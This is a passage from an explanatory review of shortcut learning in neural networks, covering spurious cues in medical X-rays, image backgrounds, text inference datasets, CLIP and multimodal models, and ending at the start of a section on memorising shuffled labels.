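Training at a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%) and used scanners from different manufacturers. The hospital's archive also stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

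### COVID-19 collections with a different source for each answer

In the pneumonia study, both hospitals had patients with and without the disease. Early COVID-19 datasets often took all their positive scans from one source and all their negative scans from another, so a model could predict the label perfectly by identifying the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed one such dataset. Its 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH.

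Networks trained on these images did very well on an ordinary test but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from Valencia, in Spain. If that means half of the AUC above 0.5, a score of 0.98 would fall to 0.74. The researchers considered other explanations. Simpler models showed the same gap, so network size did not explain it. Another possibility was that published figures may show unusually clear cases, while some Spanish patients, whose labels came from laboratory tests, may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

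To find the cues, they made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the network's output. Their method compares the output for a scan with the outputs for many reference scans and divides the difference among the pixels. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and arrows drawn on the published figures.

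To test the markers, the researchers then swapped them between a positive scan and a negative one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative scan and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive scan. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative scan, where they tended to appear in positive ones, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These edits show that the network used the marker and the patient's position, but a few images aren't enough to tell how much of its overall accuracy came from them.

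DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. They reason that half of it disappeared in Valencia, and part of the rest could come from cues present in both places. For example, networks could still identify a patient's sex at a new hospital, which would help if more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure how much such cues contributed.

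Taking all the scans from one region, Valencia, did not solve the problem. Networks trained on them also did well on an ordinary test and badly on the other dataset. The positive and negative scans still came from separate collections, which covered different hospitals and periods. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) independently found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

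Better data collection can remove at least some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used classifiers that each check for a particular cue, such as the sharpness of the image. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative scans, the dataset contains that cue. The study found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain other cues, because each classifier detects only the kind it was built for.

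### Knee X-rays and beer

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet18 networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans, a task that should have been impossible. They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients at five clinical sites, and the patients' own reports of what they ate and drank (Witherspoon, 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). The networks achieved an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

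Neither score is high. Given one patient who avoids beer and one who doesn't, the first network would rank them correctly 73% of the time. Dartmouth Health's announcement, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, describes the results as highly accurate. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a scholarly commentary, calls the accuracy for beans "moderate", which is a better description.

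Suppose a team reports that a network can predict a disease from an image in which doctors see no sign of it. The network's score shows that something in the image is correlated with the disease, but not that the disease changed the patient's body. This is true even of higher scores, since the hospital alone was enough to reach an AUC of 0.861 in the pneumonia study. Hill and colleagues conclude that claims to have discovered a new medical signal need much more evidence than a correlation.

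A network could predict beer drinking from these images even if beer had no effect on the knee. In a separate study of the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that a ResNet18 could identify the clinical site with over 95% accuracy, and that patients and their outcomes differed between sites. If people near one site drink more beer, a network could use the site to predict beer drinking. It might also use sex and age, since networks can estimate both from medical images and drinking habits vary with both. Predictions based on these cues would be statistically sound but poor evidence that beer affects the knee.

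Hill and colleagues also tried to remove the cues. When they removed variables such as the clinical site or the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, the networks found other patterns, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. A network could even learn the year of an X-ray. Dartmouth Health describes the attempts to remove such biases as only marginally successful.

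Accidental cues can be hard to remove, partly because a single cause can leave many traces. The clinical site where a knee is imaged may affect the image's contrast, its markers and the position of the knee. Suppose three such traces each identify which of two sites an image came from with 90% accuracy, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right 97.2% of the time. Removing one trace lowers this to 90%, and removing a second leaves it at 90%. To remove the information about the site, an engineer would have to find every trace.

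However, if a network's score holds up after a cue is removed, the network may have switched to another cue or may never have used the first one. Hill and colleagues caution that showing a network can learn a variable, such as the year, does not prove that it uses that variable in another task. Training a network to identify the site therefore shows only that a shortcut is available. The pneumonia study went further by varying how well the hospital predicted the disease and measuring the effect on the network.

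### A photographer's tag and a missing tank experiment

A well-known case outside medicine comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that identified horses by a source tag, a line of text near the bottom of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody noticed the tags when creating the benchmark.

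The researchers found the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the classifier's output and works back to the pixels. In a neural network, each unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the units below it in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. The values in the resulting heatmap add up to the original output. In many horse photographs, the heatmap was concentrated on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these photographs, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car, the classifier's output changed to "horse". They tested individual photographs, so there is no figure for accuracy on the whole collection without tags.

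This was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program and not a neural network. It summarises small edge patterns statistically and applies a linear rule to the summary. It summarises different areas of the image separately, which may have made a tag in a regular position easy to use. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a neural network on the same photographs, and removing the tag left its answer virtually unchanged. Ordinary test scores did not reveal this difference. The preprint *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports average precision for horses, a measure of how well a classifier ranks horse images above others, of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

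The researchers attribute the network's resistance partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection that includes several kinds of horse-like animals. Such training had not protected the networks in the single-pixel experiments, where every image contained the pixel. Here only one horse photograph in five had the tag, so a network that relied on it alone would have missed the rest.

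The neural network also used a shortcut. It needed square images, so the researchers had filled out the shorter sides by repeating the border pixels. For photographs of aeroplanes, this usually added plain blue sky, and the network used the added strips to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye. They found it later with a program that shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones, so that a person can check a few groups instead of thousands of images. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

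A more famous story, about an army that supposedly trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, has no such evidence behind it. In the story, the network did well on test photographs but failed in the field because it had learned to recognise the weather, which differed between the photographs with tanks and those without. Nobody has traced the story to an actual experiment with a known dataset, network or score, and retellings disagree on the details. The tank story is folklore, though the hospital cases show that something similar could easily happen.

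### Answering from one sentence of a pair

The wording of text datasets can contain accidental cues. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For some widely used datasets, paid workers wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels. An easy way to contradict "A man is playing a guitar" is to write "The man is not playing a guitar", so "not" can become a cue for contradiction.

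Suppose the three labels are equally common, and "not" appears in 30% of the hypotheses labelled contradiction and 5% of those with each of the other labels. Then 30 of every 40 hypotheses that contain "not", or 75%, are contradictions, whatever the premise.

Researchers can test for such cues by training a model on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the model should do no better than always giving the most common label. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, a 2019 survey, reports that these models do significantly better. It also describes a task with questions about a conversation, where cues from earlier in the conversation were enough to guess the right answer up to 84% of the time.

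Like the network that identified the hospital, a hypothesis-only model shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Checking that requires a test where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the premise "The shop is closed" with the hypothesis "The shop is not open". A model that relies on "not" will label this pair a contradiction, although the premise implies the hypothesis.

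The evidence on recent language models is less specific. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, includes large language models among the affected systems because they pick up on patterns in prompts, but this doesn't settle whether they still answer inference questions from a single word. The hypothesis-only models learned from the dataset that contained the cue, whereas people usually give a current language model the question without first training it on that dataset. The model could have learned to use the same cue if its training text included that dataset or similar ones. Otherwise it had less opportunity to learn it, and the older results are weak evidence of how it behaves.

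### The limits of heatmaps and tests at other hospitals

Heatmaps work best when the accidental cue is in a different part of the image from the medical evidence. If a map highlights a metal marker, the network is probably using something with no medical meaning. If it highlights a lung, the network may be responding to fluid in the lung or to the contrast that a particular scanner produces there, and the map looks the same in either case.

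Some cues have no particular location. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) distinguishes local shortcuts, such as a red square, from diffuse ones, such as noise spread evenly over the image. Diffuse shortcuts emerge in a network's earlier layers and local ones in its later layers. Cues may also be invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks predicted a patient's race from medical images, although human experts could see no sign of it. A radiologist looking at the highlighted area would not know which cue the network had used.

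Testing at another hospital does not require anyone to guess the cue, but it changes many things at once. In the pneumonia study, all the Indiana scans came from outpatients, whereas most of the Mount Sinai scans came from inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Curators in Indiana labelled the scans by hand from radiologists' reports, while Mount Sinai's labels came from software that counted a scan as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Any of these differences could change the model's score even if it used no shortcut.

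A network can also pass a test at another hospital while using a shortcut. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a drain into the chest. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and it predicts the diagnosis because a doctor has already made it. Zech and colleagues point out that a network relying on such signs of treatment may work well at other hospitals, since their doctors insert drains too. It could still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not yet been treated. Exposing this shortcut requires a test on untreated patients, who may well be at the same hospital.

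Newer methods try to change one thing at a time in realistic images. *RoentMod* (2025) adds signs of a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. Its developers argue that existing tools can identify shortcuts but cannot measure their effect on performance. In a 2026 version of the study, *RoentMod* added one disease at a time to scans without any findings, and existing diagnostic models' predictions for other diseases also rose. The models may use one disease as a cue for another because the two often occur together. But some lung diseases look alike on an X-ray, and an edit meant to add one may introduce genuine signs of another, so not every such increase is evidence of a shortcut. Adding edited scans to the training data improved diagnosis on two datasets from the same sources as the training scans and on two from elsewhere.

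Researchers are still unsure how common these shortcuts are in medical AI. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for detecting them, lists documented cases that include chest drains and a scanner whose identity predicted hip fractures perfectly. The list shows how varied the cues are, but not how often they occur, because researchers tend to publish the striking cases and most imaging studies don't test for shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML* also warns that when hospitals adapt a large pretrained model to many different tasks, a cue encoded in that model can affect all of them.

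## Recognising animals and objects by their background

Pasture is the textbook example of an accidental cue for recognising cows. The cow that goes unrecognised on a beach comes from a figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows three photographs of cows with the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service, gave them. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the five most confident labels included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The third photograph, also by the sea, got "mammal" at 0.96 but not "cow".

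Three photographs can't show that the grass caused the difference in labels, since the cows may also have differed in size, pose or lighting. The service can give an image many labels, but the figure shows only the top five, so "cow" may have ranked sixth for the cow on the beach, with a confidence of up to 0.97. Beery and colleagues offered the figure as anecdotal evidence and spent the rest of the paper on a measurement.

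### Camera traps at known and new locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera in the wild that takes pictures when heat or motion triggers it. All its pictures have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal, such as coyotes and birds. They trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on 13,553 images from ten of the locations. They tested it on images the same cameras took on other days and on images from nine new locations in the same region.

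| Images | Error at known locations | Error at new locations | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points | 115% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points | 140% |

Cropping removed most of the scenery and halved the gap in percentage points, but the network still made 2.4 times as many errors at new locations as at known ones. Other differences between the locations must matter too, unless the little background left in the crops is enough to mislead the network. For example, some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, and they photographed animals from different angles and distances. The halving does not isolate the effect of the background, because cropping also enlarges small animals and removes the need to locate them.

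Location could have helped the network at the known cameras, because each had its own mix of species. If 80% of the animals at one camera were opossums, a network that recognised the camera by its rocks could label every animal there an opossum and be right 80% of the time, much as the pneumonia network could use the hospital. It would lose this advantage at a new location. Beery and colleagues argue that a change in the mix of species probably doesn't explain the gap, because the two test sets had similar proportions of each species overall. That comparison doesn't cover the mix at individual cameras, so some of the low error at known locations may come from recognising the camera.

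More images from the same places barely helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the available images per location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Adding training locations beyond the second also made little difference, though the researchers expected an improvement with many more than ten. They estimated that a class needed 10,000 training examples to reach the same error at new locations as it did with 500 at known ones. This factor of twenty is rough, because the lines behind the estimate fit the data loosely. Penalising the network during training for inner features that reveal the location brought no improvement.

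Detection generalised to new locations much better than classification did. A detector, which draws a box around each animal, had an average precision of about 77% at known locations and 71% at new ones. Using the most confident detection from each burst of frames raised both figures to about 85%.

### Recombining objects and backgrounds in ImageNet-9

To separate the effect of the background from that of the camera, researchers need images that differ only in their background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made such images from ImageNet photographs, which they sorted into nine broad classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, musical instruments, primates and fish. The collection, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They traced each object's outline with a program called GrabCut and pasted the object onto the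 background of another photograph. To make background-only images, they covered the rectangle around the object with copies of a strip of the surrounding background.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes, in a set about four times the size of the main one.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
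| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 71.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% |

Xiao and colleagues define the background gap as the accuracy lost when the background stops matching the class:

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{same class}} - A_{\text{random class}} = 89.9 - 75.6 = 14.3 \text{ points}$$

Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs instead would give a 20.7-point drop in accuracy, but 6.4 points of that drop occur even when the new background comes from the right class. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, which can confuse a network whatever the new background shows. Images with same-class backgrounds have these flaws too, so comparing the two sets of pasted images removes most of the flaws' effect.

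The score of 43.6% on backgrounds alone is far above the 11.1% expected from guessing. A network trained only on backgrounds scored slightly higher, with 50.3% on new backgrounds and 49.1% on complete photographs. Some of this accuracy may come from the object's size, which the covered rectangle can still reveal. A network trained on objects against plain black, with no natural backgrounds, scored 22.6% on the background-only images.

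A high score on backgrounds alone shows only that the images contain a cue that can help predict the label, as with the language models that saw only one sentence of a pair. The background gap shows that a network uses the background even when the object is in view.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the foregrounds, at least one background led the network to predict the background's class. This test is demanding, since one misleading background from a large collection is enough for the network to fail. The most misleading insect background led the network to predict an insect in 52% of the images that combined it with other objects, but many insect backgrounds rarely had this effect.

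In unaltered photographs, the background caused a network trained on the smaller set to give the wrong answer in only about 3% of cases, judging by its answers to the object and the background separately. The background seemed to help much more often. The network classified about 35% of the photographs correctly as a whole but incorrectly when the object had a random background, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that it needs the background for these images. The 35% figure is probably too high, because it comes from comparing pasted images with originals, and the same network lost 12 points of accuracy from pasting even when the new background came from the right class.

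More accurate networks depended less on the background. Among five networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, the least accurate had a background gap of 13.6 points and the most accurate had a gap of 7.8. More accurate networks also tended to classify images better from the background alone, but their accuracy on objects with the wrong background rose faster. A network can therefore get better at using the background and still depend on it less, if its ability to recognise the object improves more.

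It remains unexplained why networks trained on the whole of ImageNet had smaller gaps (6 to 14 points) than networks trained on the nine broad classes (13 to 22 points). Many of ImageNet's thousand classes are similar breeds or species that live in the same surroundings, so telling them apart might force a network to look at the animal. But dividing the broad classes into 144 narrow ones shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training images made no noticeable difference.

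### The cost of training on random backgrounds

An obvious remedy is to train on images whose backgrounds don't help identify the object, as Xiao and colleagues did with the pasted images. The table compares three ResNet-50 networks, each trained on the same number of images.

| Training images | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
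| Pasted, same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
| Pasted, random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

Training on random backgrounds closed the gap completely and raised accuracy on randomly combined images by 18 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by almost 13 points, but most of that drop seems to come from training on cut-and-paste images, because the network in the middle row, which trained on pasted images with informative backgrounds, lost 11 points too. Compared with that network, the one trained on random backgrounds scored only 1.8 points lower on ordinary photographs and 20 points higher on random combinations.

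More training data can raise a network's accuracy on mismatched images without removing its dependence on backgrounds. The network trained on four times as many ordinary photographs scored 75.6% on random backgrounds, more than the network trained on such backgrounds, but its background gap was still 14.3 points.

### Datasets with a bias built in

ImageNet-9 measures a dependence on backgrounds that networks learned from photographs nobody had arranged to teach it. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built a correlation between bird and background into Waterbirds, an earlier dataset of pasted birds, by giving 95% of the birds a matching background. Every Waterbirds image is a composite, so the edges left by pasting are unlikely to explain the gap between the standard network's average accuracy (97.3%) and its worst-group accuracy (60.0%).

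Because the researchers chose the 95% figure, Waterbirds shows how a network responds to a correlation of known strength, but not how strong such correlations are in ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues point out that the training method Sagawa and colleagues proposed, which concentrates on the group on which the network performs worst, works only if someone can specify the misleading cue in advance.

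A classifier that mistook huskies for wolves is a better-known example of deliberate bias, though people often describe the bias as accidental. For *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose training photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They wanted a bad classifier to test whether their method of explaining predictions would help people notice the fault. The snow was a planted cue, like the single pixel, so the experiment is not evidence that an ordinary collection of wolf photographs would teach a network to rely on snow.

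### Image models trained on web-scale data

The networks described so far learned from at most about a million photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures their similarity. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a short text for each possible label and picks the closest match, without training on that particular task. Data this varied might include enough cows on beaches to break the link with grass.

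CounterAnimal, a 2024 benchmark with 45 classes of animal, is intended to measure how much CLIP relies on the background. It divides the photographs of each animal into an easy set and a hard set, and the hard set is meant to show the animal against unusual backgrounds. CLIP is less accurate on the hard set, and the drop is used as the measure of that reliance.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that reading. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as the poses of the flamingos. To find the causes of CLIP's errors, they divided each image into regions of similar content, blocked the regions one at a time, and recorded how much the match with the predicted label weakened. They attributed an error to the background if the influential regions overlapped mainly with it.

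One version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all images:

| Set | Images misclassified | Share of errors due to background | Images misclassified because of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.1% | 6.23% | 2.0% |
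| Hard | 46.6% | 7.26% | 3.4% |

By this count, the background accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two sets. The most common type of error was confusing similar animals, as when CLIP labelled a jaguar a cheetah.

This convincingly shows that the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of background use, but the method may also undercount errors caused by the background. Suppose an animal's coat and shape fit "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally well, and open grassland leads the network to choose "cheetah". Blocking the animal would weaken the match far more than blocking the grass, so the method would attribute the error to the animal, even though a different background would have prevented it.

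In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) sorted the mistakes of 962 models, some of them trained on billions of images. After correcting for incomplete labels, they found that confusion between similar classes explained up to 88% of the errors on living things and up to 50% of those on man-made objects. They attributed an error to spurious correlation when the model predicted an absent class that often appears alongside the true one, and these errors were more common for man-made objects. When several explanations fitted an error, they chose the least serious, so a mistake between two similar animals counts as confusion between similar classes even if the background caused it. Their results suggest that spurious correlations may not be worst for animals, the most common subjects of this research.

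### Controlled backgrounds for CLIP

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset called COVAR to change backgrounds directly. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. They then varied the object's size, viewpoint, position and orientation, which brought the total to 396,000 images.

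Changing the background lowered the accuracy of the same CLIP model by an average of 23.8 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The share of errors due to the background was 15.6%, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The average drop is an upper estimate of the background's effect, because the comparison is with unedited photographs and some of the loss may come from flaws that the editing model introduced. COVAR lacks the control used in ImageNet-9, where the researchers also move the object to another background of the same class.

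Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 versions of CLIP and related models. On the images with new backgrounds, the models' accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%. Making the object smaller lowered accuracy the most. The best model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 39.3%, and the background's share of its errors rose from 15.9% to 30.4%. A smaller object shows less detail and leaves more of the image to the background, so one would expect the background to have more influence.

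The background caused errors on about 5.5% of all images for the most accurate model, compared with about 7.3% for the least accurate. This improvement is modest, and as in ImageNet-9 it goes together with better recognition overall, since the most accurate model got 34.8% of the images wrong and the least accurate 52.1%. The researchers conclude that larger models don't escape the problem, since the background causes a similar share of their errors (15.9% for the most accurate model and 14.0% for the least accurate), but that measure doesn't account for the drop in total errors.

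### Objects that multimodal models see in the right surroundings

Multimodal language models answer questions about images in ordinary text. They can report an object that isn't there because the scene suggests it, an error that a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot make.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cues automatically. For each object, GPT-4 proposed things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked real photographs by how clearly they showed each proposed cue. The researchers showed several models the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking and asked, in three wordings, whether the object was present. The table gives their results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A later revision added Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026.

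| Model | Object present, cue present: "yes" | Object present, no cue: "yes" | Object absent, cue present: "yes" | Object absent, no cue: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Every model recognised objects less often without the cue and reported absent objects more often with it. The cues include other objects as well as backgrounds. LLaVA, for example, tended to report a bird when the image showed a bird feeder.

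The gaps are larger than those for a typical cue because Hosseini and colleagues tested up to 32 candidates per object and reported only the one with the largest gap. With 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and an accuracy near 90%, chance alone would typically shift a single gap by about 4 points, and choosing the largest of many gaps favours those that chance has widened. A comparison with random rankings indicated that the gaps exceed what chance would produce. But the photographs are natural, so those without the cue may also be harder to classify for other reasons. A fire hydrant in a warehouse, for example, may be partly hidden or badly lit. The researchers warn that their figures can't be used to rank the models, because the chosen cues differ between models.

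In a further experiment, Qwen2-VL received inputs without the parts that showed the object. It still reported the object in 35.3% of the COCO images with a strong cue and in 15.1% of those without one. The model does not normally receive such incomplete images, which may have raised both rates, but the difference between the two rates again depends on the surroundings.

When the researchers told three of the models to concentrate on key details and avoid being misled by the background, all three reported absent objects more often in images with the cue. LLaVA's rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking for a general description of the image first reduced these mistakes, but it also made the models miss more of the objects that were there. Simple classifiers trained on the output of an image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model, depended similarly on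 the cues. At least part of the problem therefore arises before the language model is involved.

### Recognition and the distance between object and scene

Most of these tests compare a suitable background with an unsuitable one, but some backgrounds are more unsuitable than others. A chicken yard, for example, is a less odd background for a duck than for a television. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) measured how accuracy changes as the object and the scene become less related.

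They needed a distance between classes, and took it from the last layer of trained classifiers. That layer holds a list of weights for each class, and the network chooses the class whose weights best match its description of the image. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the weights for two classes, their distance is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

If each class had only two weights, a hen at (1, 0) would be at a distance of 0.2 from a duck at (0.8, 0.6) and 1 from a television at (0, 1). Bersch and colleagues put such distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. They erased the original objects from ImageNet photographs, pasted in objects from 918 classes, and ranked each combination by the distance between the new object's class and the old one's. The main experiment used 260 backgrounds and 953,862 composite images.

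All 35 models the researchers tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 farthest classes than for the 25 nearest, with an average loss of 14.5 points. Every image in this comparison is a composite, so the comparison has much the same advantage as the background gap. The average loss was still 9.9 points after the researchers adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out object.

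The decline is an average over many scenes, and on 76 of the 260 backgrounds accuracy tended to rise with distance. More of these exceptions were rooms, roads and other human surroundings than natural scenes such as forests and coasts, which mostly followed the general trend. Natural scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but Bersch and colleagues did not test this.

The result also depends on how one measures distance. Using classifiers to define the scale used to test other classifiers risks circularity, so the researchers checked 21 models from families that had not contributed to the scale. These still lost 13.3 points on average, and a scale based on three independently pretrained networks gave a similar decline. But when they measured distance by the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy first fell and then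 rose again. The steady decline therefore holds for distance as image classifiers represent it, but there is no evidence yet that it holds for distance as people would judge it.

One vision transformer was also examined tile by tile. In some of its errors, many image tiles indicated the right object, and in 98.7% of these cases the correct class was among the network's top five answers. A rule that sometimes promoted the second choice, depending on where the tiles supporting that choice lay, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to choose the rule. However, most of the decline with distance came from images in which few tiles indicated the object, so better use of the tiles' information would solve only part of the problem.

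These results and those for COVAR and SpurLens make it unlikely that web-scale training has removed models' reliance on the background. The distance study is the weakest evidence for this, because it included only one version of CLIP, which followed the general trend.

### When the background is legitimate evidence

An ideal system might still use the background. Xiao and colleagues note that people use it too, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. If most animals in a region's pastures are cows, a blurred brown animal in one of those pastures is probably a cow.

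Probability theory gives the background a definite weight. Take the earlier collection of 100 photographs, with 50 cows, 47 of them on grass, and 50 camels, 2 of them on grass. Grass is then $0.94/0.04 = 23.5$ times as likely behind a cow as behind a camel. If the animal's appearance does not otherwise depend on the ground, the evidence multiplies:

$$\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid \text{shape, grass})}{P(\text{camel} \mid \text{shape, grass})} = \frac{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{cow})}{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{camel})} \times 23.5$$

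Cows and camels are equally common here, so the grass alone gives odds of 23.5 to 1 in favour of a cow. Suppose a camel on grass is four times as likely as a cow on grass to produce a particular blurred outline. The odds are then $23.5/4$, or about 6 to 1, in favour of a cow. Answering "cow" is correct reasoning, although it will sometimes be wrong. In a sharp photograph, the shape might favour a camel by 1,000 to 1, which makes the combined odds about 43 to 1 in favour of a camel. The grass should then make no difference to the answer.

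A network that labels a photograph "cow" because of the background, even when the photograph clearly shows something else, is giving the background more weight than its training data justify. The ImageNet-9 results suggest that this happens, since most of the objects are easy for a person to recognise, yet changing the background still changed many of the networks' labels. Xiao and colleagues infer that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, although they did not test people on the same images.

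Using the background is also an error when its relation to the object has changed. On a farm where camels stand on grass as often as cows do, the factor of 23.5 should be 1, and the blurred animal is probably a camel. The network can't infer this change from a single photograph, so someone has to supply that information or examples from the farm.

Relying on the background can defeat a classifier's purpose even where the background is correlated with the species. An ecologist may set up camera traps to learn whether a species has moved into a new habitat. A classifier that treats the habitat as evidence against that species will tend to miss the first arrivals. In a routine count of common species at the same cameras, using the background this way could make the results more accurate.

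## Memorising shuffled labels

The planted pixel, the hospital and the pasture each carried information about the label. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, removed that information by assigning random labels to the training images. Their networks still learned almost every label. This is memorisation rather than a shortcut, but it matters for shortcuts because it shows that networks can memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary labels, so low training error does not prove that a network has found a real regularity in its training set.

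### Six versions of the same data

Zhang and colleagues used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, and the 1,281,167 training photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, at least 24 per training image. On ImageNet they trained a full-size Inception-v3. They prepared the data in six ways.

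| Condition | Labels | Images |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | correct | original |
| Partly corrupted labels | each replaced, with probability $p$, by a random category | original |
| Shuffled labels | all replaced by random categories | original |
| Shuffled pixels | correct | pixels rearranged in the same way for every image |
| Random pixels | correct | pixels rearranged in a different way for each image |
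| Gaussian noise | correct | random values with the mean and variance of the originals |

The network, the optimiser and its settings stayed the same. The random labels did not change between passes through the data, so a network could learn them by repetition.

Rearranging the pixels in the same way for every image removes no information, but it separates neighbouring pixels, and convolutional networks rely on neighbourhoods. It should make no difference to a fully connected network, whose architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. If the pixels are rearranged differently for each image, an image keeps only its overall mix of colours, and if they are replaced with Gaussian noise, it keeps nothing. The correct labels are then almost as arbitrary as shuffled ones.

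The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 without regularisation (techniques meant to prevent overfitting). The test images kept their true labels, and guessing at random among the ten classes would score 10%.

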